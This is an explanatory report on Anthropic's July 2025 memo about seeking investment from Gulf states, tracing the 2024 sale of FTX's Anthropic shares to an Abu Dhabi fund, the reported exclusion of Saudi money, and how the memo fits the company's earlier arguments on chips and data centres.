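# Anthropic's 2025 memo on taking investment from Gulf states

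## Anthropic, the Gulf funds and what the company had said before July 2025

Anthropic is an AI company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich "dictators" and argued that Anthropic needed the money to keep up with its rivals. The magazine WIRED obtained the memo and published parts of it.

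The memo drew attention because Amodei wrote it. He had argued publicly since the previous autumn that democracies must control the most powerful AI, and his company had urged Washington to keep the largest AI data centres out of countries whose loyalties it doubted. A reader who knew those arguments could conclude that Amodei had given up a principle because Anthropic needed money. How fair that is depends partly on what Anthropic had promised, rather than what it had argued.

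### The company and its costs

Amodei left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2020. According to the investment analysts at Contrary Research, 14 other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually left to join Anthropic. In a public interview in March 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he left because the founders thought AI would matter enormously and did not feel that OpenAI's leadership took making it safe seriously enough.

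Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form for companies that pursue a social purpose alongside profit. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) describes a statutory duty to balance the mission against shareholders' returns. Contrary Research adds that the board must still try to increase profits for shareholders, but may lawfully prioritize its mission of ensuring that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". Directors have little guidance on how to use this latitude. They could cite the mission as a reason to turn a Gulf fund away, or as a reason to take the money, on the view that a poorer Anthropic would have less say in how AI develops.

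AI companies need money on this scale because of how they improve their models. Around 2019 Amodei and some of his colleagues at OpenAI saw that models got better at almost every mental task when trained with more computing power and more data, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that a model then cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which an academic grant could cover. By 2025 the companies with the most capable models were approaching $10 billion. Amodei estimates that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year, but that companies respond by training more capable models, so their spending rises about tenfold a year.

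In advice to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

No company of Anthropic's size could pay for training on this scale out of its own sales. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, put its value at $60 billion in May 2025, so one $10 billion training run would have cost a sixth of that. When his interviewer at the Council asked what could stop AI progress, Amodei named three things, including a market fall that left AI companies short of capital.

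### The funds and the states behind them

Few investors can provide that much money. Several of those that can are sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and some of the largest are in the Gulf. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) held $524 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had close to $1 trillion, according to DW's *Trump helps Gulf states become AI powers amid China fears* (2025).

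Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, works through several linked bodies. Mubadala is one of its sovereign wealth funds, and G42 is its main AI company, in which Microsoft has invested more than $1.5 billion. In 2024 the two launched MGX, a technology investor. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) identifies MGX's chairman as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42. He is a brother of the UAE's president and of Sheikh Mansour, who chairs Mubadala. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX raised $49 billion for its first fund. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

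All three Gulf states are hereditary monarchies without political parties, and their voters cannot remove the people who control the funds. In Saudi Arabia the king holds absolute power, and his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, runs the government and chairs the Public Investment Fund. The emir of Qatar, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, appoints the ministers, and in 2024 a referendum ended the country's short-lived elections for part of its advisory council. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the UAE's president, who has always been the ruler of Abu Dhabi. Half the members of the UAE's federal council are elected, but the rulers decide who may vote and the council only advises.

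### Early 2025: chips out, money in

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, took Gulf money first. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. The Gulf fund MGX was one of the four initial funders, with SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers: close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls. The Gulf states were in the middle tier. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it.

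That month President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Guests at a lunch in Riyadh included Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, Ruth Porat of Google and Andy Jassy of Amazon, according to DW. Anthropic's leaders were absent. Nvidia agreed to sell hundreds of thousands of high-end chips to Humain, a new AI company that the Saudi fund owns outright.

The larger agreement came in Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus, the biggest outside the United States. The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* notes, in a list of related stories, that G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?* (2025) cites three people familiar with the talks, who said the deal would provide hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's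 best chips a year, with the vast majority going to American cloud companies and about 100,000 to G42. Anthropic had told the White House that one frontier training run would need five gigawatts by 2027, so by the company's own estimate the campus would be big enough to train a frontier model.

Administration officials hoped that the chips would draw the Gulf towards the United States. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that rejecting these countries would "drive them into China's arms". Sceptics feared that China would gain access to the chips anyway, by smuggling them or renting them remotely. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) expected the Gulf states to keep hedging between the two powers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) took a middle position in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, arguing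 that Washington had considerable leverage and that the deals should be judged by whether Trump had used it to reduce the risks.

Albergotti describes the bargain as American technology for the region in exchange for investment in the US, some of which could pay for American companies' AI plans. Anthropic had spent months criticising one half of this bargain.

### What Anthropic had argued

The broadest statement is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do. In its section on peace and governance, he wrote that democracies must be able to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", and that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate". He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain (the chips and data centres that AI needs), build quickly,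 and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then offer a share of AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries that agreed to support its efforts to promote democracy. The section doesn't discuss who may own shares in an AI company, but the strategy leaves room for deals with undemocratic governments if they support those efforts.

From January 2025 Amodei turned this into advice on chips. On 6 January he and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for stronger export controls against China in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They wanted the largest and most critical AI data centres kept "within the U.S. and its closest partners". They also wrote that countries China might use to get round the controls should receive American chips only if they met security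 standards that outsiders could verify. Later that month Amodei made the case against China again in an essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which readers discussed under the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

Anthropic's March advice to the White House dealt more directly with the Gulf. The company warned that "authoritarian regimes" were "already actively courting American AI companies with promises of abundant, low-cost energy". The text names no country, but the footnote cites two articles about data centres in the Middle East. Anthropic said that if American developers trained models or stored model weights in such places, the host state could steal the weights or use its hold over the site for "disruption or coercion". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Also in March, Amodei told the Council on Foreign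 Relations that it was better to build in the United States or allied countries than in "countries that have divided loyalties", which "could literally just abscond with a datacenter".

This opposition was conditional. In the same interview, Amodei said that middle-tier countries could have a very large number of chips if the companies hosting the chips gave security guarantees. Anthropic asked the White House to require agreements between governments before any country at high risk of smuggling hosted more than 50,000 American chips. Such a country would have to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

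On 29 April the company defended the Diffusion Rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that some nations would offer American firms "hundreds of billions, if not more" in investment and energy to build on their territory, and again the footnote points to the Middle East. But Anthropic also argued that, because chips were scarce and the rule capped exports, foreign states with AI ambitions could get computing power at scale only by "investing in the United States' AI infrastructure" and obeying American export controls. The company counted that as a merit of the rule. Three months before the memo, then, it was content for foreign governments to invest in America as long as the data centres stayed there too. A stake in an American data centre is different from a stake in the company that trains the models, and Anthropic did not discuss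 the latter.

Anthropic's response to the Gulf deals themselves was muted. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said at a conference in May that America should want data centres on American chips in many countries. He added that powerful AI would turn them into "factories that can turn out both cars and tanks", so those in countries less close to the United States would need very careful scrutiny. Albergotti cites a single unnamed person as saying that Ben Buchanan, an adviser to Anthropic who had helped design the Diffusion Rule under Biden, opposed the deal with the Gulf states behind the scenes. Anthropic declined to comment, and it is unclear whether Buchanan was acting for the company.

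### Whether any of it was a promise

These items do not all bind the company in the same way. In the table, a published policy is a rule Anthropic announced for its own conduct. A public argument is its case for what governments or the industry should do. A private practice is something the company or its people did without announcing a rule.

| Date | Item | Kind | Bearing on who may invest |
|---|---|---|---|
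| From 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do | Published policy | None |
| 2024 | Refusal of Saudi money in the sale of Anthropic shares by the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX | Private practice | Direct, for one country |
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay on democracies and AI | Public argument | None stated |
| January 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger on chips and data centres; Amodei's DeepSeek essay | Public argument | None stated |
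| March 2025 | Anthropic's advice to the White House; Amodei's interview | Public argument | None stated; the worry is where data centres stand |
| April 2025 | Anthropic's comment on the Diffusion Rule | Public argument | Favours foreign investment in US infrastructure |
| May 2025 | Clark's conference remarks | Public argument | None stated |
| May 2025 | Buchanan's reported opposition to the Gulf deal | Private practice, unconfirmed | None reported |
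| Until mid-2025 | No fundraising from Gulf sovereign funds | Private practice | Direct |

There is no known published commitment from before July 2025 in which Anthropic ruled out Gulf money. The only published policy in the table covers dangerous capabilities and model security. The charge that Anthropic broke a promise therefore fails, at least if taken literally.

The memo is still open to a charge of inconsistency, though the charge is stronger for some earlier statements than others. The arguments about data centres do not apply easily to shares, because a government with a data centre on its soil can seize the machines or copy the weights, and a minority shareholder can do neither. The fear of coercion does apply, since a company can come to depend on an investor's future funding much as it can on a host country's electricity. The essay on democracies fits poorly with the memo for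 another reason. Amodei had imagined authoritarian governments sharing in AI's gains as a reward for backing the democratic coalition, but an ordinary sale of shares does not require investors to back it.

Seeking Gulf investment departed most clearly from Anthropic's own past practice. Bloomberg wrote in September 2025 that the company had "previously ignored" Middle Eastern sovereign wealth. That does not establish whether Anthropic had stayed away on principle or had found enough money elsewhere. Only its refusal of Saudi investment shows that it had turned down a Gulf state.

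## The 2024 sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

Anthropic refused Saudi money in the first half of 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold a stake of nearly 8% in Anthropic. The largest buyer, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, signed its contract sixteen months before Amodei wrote the memo.

### How FTX came to sell

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, knew Dario and Daniela Amodei through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and time. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021. In November 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy, owing its customers billions of dollars, and its new managers had to sell its assets. By early 2024, the AI boom had more than doubled the value of its Anthropic shares, according to PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*.

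In February 2024 the managers asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell. The Block reported that their motion put the stake at 7.84% of Anthropic and proposed either an auction or private sales. They blacked out the price they hoped for to avoid discouraging higher bids. They also wanted a quick ruling, arguing that prices for young AI companies were volatile and that they might have little time to sell while demand was high, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

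The court approved the procedure on 29 February. On 22 March the managers filed a signed contract, Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024). Clifton Bay, the legal seller, was formerly Alameda Research Ventures, an investment company in Bankman-Fried's group. Anyone who objected had until 1 April to tell the court, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

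Until the court approved the sale itself, Clifton Bay could accept better offers and cut the existing buyers' allotments to make room for them. It also kept the right to pursue whatever deal would raise the most for FTX's creditors. Clifton Bay therefore cared about price and speed, and any objection to a buyer because of the government behind it would have to come from Anthropic.

### Who bought, and at what price

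Two dozen buyers agreed to buy about 29.5 million shares at $30.0045 each, for a total of $884 million. ATIC Third International Investment Company took 16,664,167 of them, or 57%. Its shares cost $1.25 less than $500 million, so ATIC had evidently set aside $500 million and bought as many whole shares as it could. The contract puts "Mubadala" in brackets after ATIC's name, and CoinDesk (2024) describes ATIC as wholly owned by Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund.

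FTX's managers later sold the rest, about 15 million shares, at about the same price. Haqshanas's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* puts the proceeds of the two sales at around $1.3 billion, a profit of roughly $800 million.

| Sale | Buyer | Shares | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ATIC (Abu Dhabi state money) | 16,664,167 | $500 million |
| March 2024 | Jane Street (US trading firm) | 3,332,833 | $100 million |
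| March 2024 | Funds managed by Fidelity | 1,499,775 | $45 million |
| March 2024 | 21 others, including the Ford Foundation | 7,969,116 | $239 million |
| Second sale | All buyers, probably including DAMAC | About 15 million | Over $450 million |

ATIC bought about 37% of FTX's Anthropic shares across both sales. FTX had owned 7.84% of Anthropic, so ATIC's purchases amounted to about 2.9% of the company.

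The other known Gulf buyer was DAMAC, a Dubai property group owned by the businessman Hussain Sajwani. DAMAC Group (2024) announced in July that it had bought $50 million of Anthropic shares from FTX. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* puts the number at about 1.67 million, again $30 a share. DAMAC is not in the March contract, and no buyer there took a block of that size, so it probably bought in the second sale. Sajwani recalls that his chief investment officer called him at 11:30 one night, with a couple of hours left to bid.

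Gulf News calls Sajwani the first notable investor from the region to buy Anthropic shares, but ATIC had probably signed before him, and it spent ten times as much. DAMAC's purchase has little bearing on whether Anthropic accepted money from Gulf governments, because DAMAC is a private company.

### Anthropic's say over the buyers

Press reports from March 2024 leave Anthropic's role unclear. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, citing CNBC, reported that the founders could reject potential investors but were not taking part in the fundraising. The contract gives a better idea of what control the company had.

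Bankruptcy sales normally pass property to the buyer free of other people's claims on it. Clifton Bay's contract made an exception for any limits on transfer in Anthropic's shareholder agreements, so Anthropic kept whatever control it already had over transfers. To complete a purchase, each buyer and Clifton Bay also had to exchange documents that included a three-way agreement with Anthropic and Anthropic's consent both to the sale and to the buyer becoming a shareholder. Anthropic therefore consented to ATIC's purchase and to ATIC becoming a shareholder, unless the parties waived that requirement.

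The contract doesn't set out the grounds on which Anthropic could have withheld consent, but it lists a "right of first refusal" agreement from January 2024 among the documents that governed the shares. Such a right usually lets a company or its existing investors buy shares on the terms that an outsider has offered. If it applied to FTX's stake, Anthropic or its investors would have had to pay $500 million to keep ATIC out this way.

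### The exclusion of Saudi Arabia

On 22 March, the day of the contract, CNBC cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money. In the passage The Block quotes, only one of them gave the reason, saying that "Anthropic executives cited national security". According to CryptoRank, CNBC reporter Kate Rooney wrote on social media that the company was "saying privately" that it would not take money from the Saudi Public Investment Fund.

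According to CryptoRank's summary of the same report, Anthropic did not plan to challenge funding from other sovereign wealth funds, including the Gulf fund Mubadala, which one source described as actively considering an investment. The contract supports this, since Mubadala's company was by far the largest buyer.

No Saudi name appears among the 24 buyers in the March contract, which shows that the Saudi fund did not buy openly. This does not rule out an indirect purchase, because several of the buyers were evidently vehicles for pooling other people's money, with names like Hiive Anthropic Series I, and the contract does not list their investors.

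None of these reports explains why Saudi Arabia was considered a security risk and Abu Dhabi was not. The form of government cannot be the reason, since hereditary rulers control both funds. Surveillance doesn't clearly distinguish them either. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) cites a 2020 investigation by Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The investigation linked numerous hacking and spying operations to Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of Mubadala's chairman. Anthropic's executives may have had a more specific worry about Saudi Arabia that has not become public.

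Anthropic has made no known public statement on whether the exclusion still holds. In June 2026, Semafor listed the UAE and Qatar as investors in Anthropic, and mentioned Saudi Arabia's Humain only as a backer of xAI. Anthropic may still be refusing Saudi money, or the Saudi fund may never have made an offer. The same month, Anthropic declined to comment for The Intercept's article on its Emirati investors.

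### New shares and resold shares

CNBC's phrase "taking money from the Saudis" is imprecise, because Anthropic would not receive any money from this sale. ATIC's $500 million went to Clifton Bay, for the benefit of FTX's customers and other creditors. Anthropic had received $500 million from FTX's investment three years earlier.

If Anthropic had sold ATIC the same number of shares itself, it would have issued 16.7 million new ones and had $500 million more to spend on chips and staff. FTX's 44.5 million shares were 7.84% of the company, so there were roughly 570 million in all. The new shares would have shrunk every existing owner's percentage by about a thirtieth.

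A sale of new shares also gives the investor more to bargain with. The company chooses whom to approach, and an investor can ask for a board seat or regular information in return for its money. ATIC could only take over Clifton Bay's existing position, with the same obligations and limits. A company that raises money every year also has a reason to keep its large investors happy. A buyer of existing shares has less of that influence, though it may gain some if the company hopes it will invest new money later.

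Buying shares from FTX is almost the same as buying them from Anthropic for anyone who objects to an autocratic government getting richer if Anthropic succeeds, because the shares rise in value by the same amount either way.

### Whether Anthropic had a principle to drop

Some later accounts suggest that Anthropic once had a general rule against taking money from Gulf states. Semafor wrote that the company "initially ruled out taking the region's money", partly on national security grounds. If that is right, the memo reversed that rule.

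The evidence from 2024 suggests a narrower exclusion. CNBC's sources named only Saudi Arabia, and Anthropic apparently consented when another Gulf state's fund bought more than half of the shares sold in March. If Anthropic had firmly objected to Gulf governments as owners, it would surely have tried to stop that purchase, or at least complained to the court. Semafor may have stretched the Saudi exclusion to cover the whole region, or it may have been describing whom Anthropic was willing to ask for money rather than whom it would accept as an owner.

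Abu Dhabi became a shareholder in 2024, when Anthropic let it buy existing shares from FTX. In the 2025 memo, Amodei proposed asking Gulf states to buy new shares, which was a real change, though a smaller one than giving up a ban. CryptoRank made this distinction in 2025 when it wrote that Anthropic had until then avoided "direct fundraising" from Middle Eastern sovereign funds. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* (2026), from a site that promotes the Emirates to Americans, overlooks it and presents MGX's 2026 investment as building on Mubadala's in 2024.

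Critics have overlooked the ATIC purchase too. The Intercept accuses Anthropic of a double standard on authoritarianism, but mentions only the Emirati investments of 2026. It reasons that the UAE's stake is probably small because MGX invested late, but ATIC bought its shares earlier, when about 2.9% of the company cost $500 million. Later share issues will have reduced that percentage, and it is unclear how much ATIC still owns, although it declared in the contract that it was not buying to resell.

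The earlier date strengthens the critics' complaint in one respect. A company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi had already bought shares in Anthropic when Amodei wrote in October 2024 that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

However, the sale is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves when it needs money. Anthropic lost nothing by turning the Saudis away, because their money would have gone to FTX's creditors, and other buyers were willing to pay the same price. By July 2025 Anthropic was raising money for itself, and if it refused a Gulf fund, it would have had to find that money elsewhere or go without it.

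## What the July 2025 memo said

*Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Amodei sent the memo to Anthropic's staff on Slack on 20 July 2025. The memo leaked to WIRED, which had published excerpts by 23 July.

The public knows the memo only through those excerpts. Other outlets worked from WIRED's article, and some introduced mistakes. Kurko (2025) writes in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that Anthropic gave up a stake in FTX, when in fact FTX sold a stake in Anthropic. Amodei conceded that the investment would probably enrich "dictators", but most reports quote only that word, so it is unclear whom he meant or how he qualified it.

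Amodei was writing to employees, so he had little reason to say that Gulf investors would gain some influence over the company unless he believed it. But he also wanted employees to accept the plan, which gave him a reason to stress how badly Anthropic needed the money and how firm its limits would be. He presented the decision as settled, writing that it had downsides but was "the right one overall". The excerpts don't show who else took part in the decision or whether the board had discussed it.

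### Why Amodei wanted the money

Amodei began his case for taking the investment by estimating that "easily $100B or more" in capital was available in the Middle East. He wrote that without it, staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder".

The estimate is plausible. The Qatari fund alone held $524 billion, though most of that was presumably tied up in other investments. But Anthropic could not have taken anything close to $100 billion. The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, reported that Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion in its Series E round in March, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and that its expected revenue for 2025 was $4 billion. Amodei guessed that the company could get "many billions" on acceptable terms.

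Anthropic's rivals were raising more money. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that week that OpenAI was filling a $40 billion round, more than eleven times the size of Anthropic's, and that Musk's xAI was seeking another $12 billion.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would find it harder to compete without Gulf money, but he did not write that it would fail. How much harder depends on how much other investors would have put in, and the excerpts give no figure for that. Two American investment firms, Founders Fund and Dragoneer, had reportedly committed over $1 billion each to OpenAI's round, and the press was already discussing a new Anthropic round at a valuation above $100 billion. Anthropic therefore had other possible sources of money, but it may not have been able to match OpenAI with those alone.

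Amodei weighed this benefit against enriching dictators, which he called "a real downside". He was "not thrilled about it", but he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

That principle is much broader than the one his critics had in mind, because a company that followed it would have to vet every customer and shareholder. A critic could accept that this is impossible and still object to Anthropic selling shares to the kind of governments it had called a danger to democracy. Amodei's reply to this narrower objection has to come from the next step in his argument, where he separated owning shares from controlling AI.

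### Shares and the AI supply chain

Anthropic had spent the spring arguing against putting the largest data centres in countries like the UAE. In the memo, Amodei explained that the company opposed large training clusters in the Middle East for the same reason it opposed sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. He wrote that it was "dangerous" to hand the AI supply chain to authoritarian governments, because AI would probably become the most powerful technology in the world and these governments could use it "to gain military dominance or to gain leverage over democratic countries".

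On this view, the danger comes from having the machines. Shareholders get a financial return but no chips or model weights, so Amodei could favour selling shares to Gulf governments while still opposing the data centres.

The memo mentioned the H20 just after the Trump administration had reversed its controls on the chip. Transformer quoted Ben Buchanan, the Anthropic adviser who had worked on the Diffusion Rule, warning that the sales threatened American dominance in AI. Amodei was evidently not softening the company's position on chips to accommodate the investment.

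Tangermann's *So Much for Ethical AI* accuses Amodei of using this distinction to twist the story in his favour, but doesn't explain why the distinction is wrong. One possible reason is that a Gulf fund could spend its profits from Anthropic's shares on chips and data centres of its own. But those profits would be small compared with what these funds already have. A fund that invested $1 billion and saw it triple would gain $2 billion, or about 0.4% of the Qatari fund's holdings. Someone who objects to enriching dictators at all will not care about the percentage, but the return on Anthropic's shares would probably do little to change what Qatar could afford.

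The larger worry is that a government might use its shareholding to influence what Anthropic does.

### Purely financial investment and soft power

To limit that influence, Amodei wanted only "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries", which would not give the investors "leverage" over the company. The published excerpts don't list what this excludes. He probably meant that a Gulf fund could buy shares and profit from them, but would get no board seat, no veto and no promise of chips or data centres in return.

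Amodei then admitted that such terms would not remove the problem. He wrote that an investor who might put in more money later has "some soft power", which would make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future".

Suppose a Gulf fund buys shares with no special rights. A year later Anthropic needs a larger sum, and the fund is one of the few investors able to provide it. The fund's managers mention that they would welcome an Anthropic data centre in their country, or that they dislike the company's campaign for export controls. Even without a threat, Anthropic's executives know that annoying the fund could lose them the next investment, and they may drop a plan before anyone complains about it.

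Anthropic was likely to face this pressure often. It had closed a round in March 2025, and by July there was talk of another.

In the published passages, Amodei does not specify what "these things" were. He had just been writing about the supply chain, so he probably meant requests to build data centres in the Gulf or train models there, and perhaps also for a say in the company's decisions. He expected them to come up, and worried that "the largest possible amounts of investment" might be difficult to get without agreeing to some of them.

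He answered that Anthropic should see how much it could raise without agreeing to anything of the kind, "and then hold firm if they ask". This was the nearest he came to a promise about the investors, and he accepted that Anthropic might have to settle for less money as a result.

Amodei's plan fits awkwardly with his reason for seeking the money. The more Anthropic needs Gulf capital to stay on the frontier, the more it would lose by refusing the investors who supply it. He estimated that billions were available without concessions, which eases the problem for a first investment but helps less with later ones, when the company may already have based its spending on getting more. In the excerpts, he did not limit how much of Anthropic the Gulf states could own, name anyone outside management who would judge whether a request went too far, or promise to tell staff about any requests.

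Press accounts often left out parts of this passage. Tangermann omits both the admission about soft power and Amodei's intention to refuse concessions. The Intercept reports the admission, describing soft power that an authoritarian government could "wield against the company", but omits the intention. Readers of either article would not learn that Amodei had considered how investors might press Anthropic and had briefly explained how he meant to respond.

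### "Erosion of Standards"

Amodei also explained how Anthropic had ended up in this position. The company had pushed for a common rule against large data centres in the Middle East. Without one, he wrote, there would be a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East".

In the race he had in mind, a company that accepts Gulf money or builds in the Gulf can train larger models than companies that stay away. The others must then follow or fall behind, and each new deal makes the next one look more normal. A government ban would stop this, because no company would lose ground to a rival by obeying it. A company that holds back on its own bears the whole disadvantage, and the Gulf states can still deal with everyone else.

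Two months earlier, Washington had removed the nearest thing to such a rule. Trump rescinded the Diffusion Rule on the day he landed in Riyadh, according to Phenomenal World's *The Arab monarchies turn to Silicon Valley* (2026). The Saudis pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States and secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Humain, the Saudi state's new AI company, also made deals, according to Kurko, with Nvidia's competitor AMD and with the cloud business of Amazon, one of Anthropic's backers.

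Transformer reported that Anthropic disclosed spending $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, compared with OpenAI's $620,000. These totals cover every issue the companies lobbied on, so they don't show how hard Anthropic lobbied on Gulf policy.

Amodei wrote that, having been unable to stop this race through a rule for everyone, "we're now stuck with it as an individual company". The subject of the sentence is "we", so on a plain reading he was including Anthropic among those who had failed. Tangermann instead takes him to be blaming the United States.

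He also wrote that the median position among his competitors "appears to be 'outsourcing our largest 5GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine'". The Abu Dhabi campus was also planned to be five gigawatts.

The Gulf deals of May 2025 support part of this, since American companies had agreed to put data centres there. But the deals don't show that most of those companies were willing to train their largest models in the region. They might have wanted the data centres mainly to serve nearby customers, which carries less risk of a host state stealing the weights of an unreleased model. Amodei may have known more from private conversations, and he did hedge with "appears". But he used this claim to argue that rivals had left Anthropic at "a significant disadvantage", and the public evidence suggested that the rivals' advantage was still mostly in the future. Even Stargate, OpenAI's project in the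 United States, had sharply scaled back its near-term plans, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cited that week.

Some controls remained after the rule failed. Three days after Amodei sent the memo, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which endorsed export controls on chips and suggested enforcing them by verifying the chips' locations. Those checks could make smuggling harder, but they would not restore the kind of rule Amodei had wanted, one that kept American companies from building in the Gulf.

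He concluded that Anthropic should try to recover some of the lost ground while "remaining less objectionable", and added that he wished the company were not in this position. That standard is undemanding because it compares Anthropic with its rivals. The company could do more in the Gulf each year and still meet it, as long as its rivals did more too.

### "Comms Headaches"

Amodei expected outsiders to accuse him of hypocrisy. Under the heading "Comms Headaches", he complained that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid", and so had a poor understanding of the real issues.

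His defence follows from the passage on standards. Anthropic had argued for a rule that would bind every company. It could still believe such a rule was the best outcome while declining to be the only company that acted as if the rule existed.

The memo drew accusations as soon as it leaked. Kurko called the plan an "ethical reversal" but thought the dilemma behind it might be unavoidable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with Amodei's 2024 essay on AI and democracy. Tangermann contrasted the memo with Claude's constitution, a set of principles for how the model should respond that draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

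The memo's comparison with the essay is more informative than its comparison with Claude's constitution, because Amodei wrote both the memo and the essay, and both concern authoritarian governments. The constitution sets out how a model should treat its users, and deriving a rule about shareholders from that would require a further argument.

Amodei was too quick to blame the criticism on stupidity. Some of it rested on misunderstandings, such as treating shares and data centres as the same thing. But a reader can understand the difference and still object to making dictators richer. Amodei had called that a real downside, so he had little reason to think everyone who gave it more weight was confused.

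### Selling Claude in the Gulf

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was interested in "serving the region commercially", and he was far more comfortable with this than with the investment. He called it a "pure positive", provided Anthropic built no data centres in the region and enforced its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. He thought sales could improve health and help economic development.

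Both conditions fit his argument about the supply chain. A customer in Doha can use Claude over the internet while the chips and the weights stay in America. Anthropic can close the account if the customer breaks the rules, but it could not easily recover a data centre that a government had seized.

"Pure positive" is still a strong description, because the customers might include the same governments whose use of AI Amodei feared, and a security service could do harm with a model it only rented. Preventing that would depend on whether Anthropic could detect the misuse and was willing to cut off the customer. Cutting off a customer would be harder if its government also owned shares in Anthropic and might buy more. In the published passages, Amodei discussed sales and investment separately and did not consider what would happen if one state were both customer and investor.

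### What the company told the press

Anthropic's response to the leak focused on sales. Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It* quotes a spokesperson's emailed statement that the company believed "fundamentally in sharing the benefits of AI" and served the Middle East and other regions commercially, in line with its usage policy.

The spokesperson did not dispute the memo in that statement or mention investors. This left unclear whether Anthropic had already approached the Emirati and Qatari funds, how much it hoped to raise from them, what it would refuse to give in return, and why it was prepared to ask these two states for money after turning Saudi Arabia away in 2024.

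The silence about investment matters because the memo did little to bind the company. Amodei had set out his limits in a private message, not in a published policy like Anthropic's rules on dangerous capabilities, and nothing in the excerpts required him to tell anyone if he changed his mind. The spokesperson publicly repeated only one of the limits he had described to staff, the usage policy, which already applied to customers everywhere.

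### Claims, predictions and promises

Evidence can settle only some of the memo's statements. In the table, a promise is anything Amodei wrote that Anthropic would do or avoid doing. The last two are implied, because he stated them as conditions for thinking sales in the region were good.

| Kind | What Amodei wrote | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | The Middle East has $100 billion or more in capital available | The size of the funds and their spending on AI |
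| Factual claim | Most rivals would train their largest models in the UAE or Saudi Arabia | Where rivals train them |
| Prediction | Staying on the frontier is substantially harder without Gulf money | The Gulf share of what Anthropic later raised |
| Prediction | Many billions are available without concessions | The sums invested, and on what terms |
| Prediction | Gulf investors will gain some soft power | Changes in how Anthropic treats their governments |
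| Prediction | Outsiders will allege hypocrisy | Press coverage, which bore it out within days |
| Promise | The investment will be purely financial | Board seats, special rights or linked deals |
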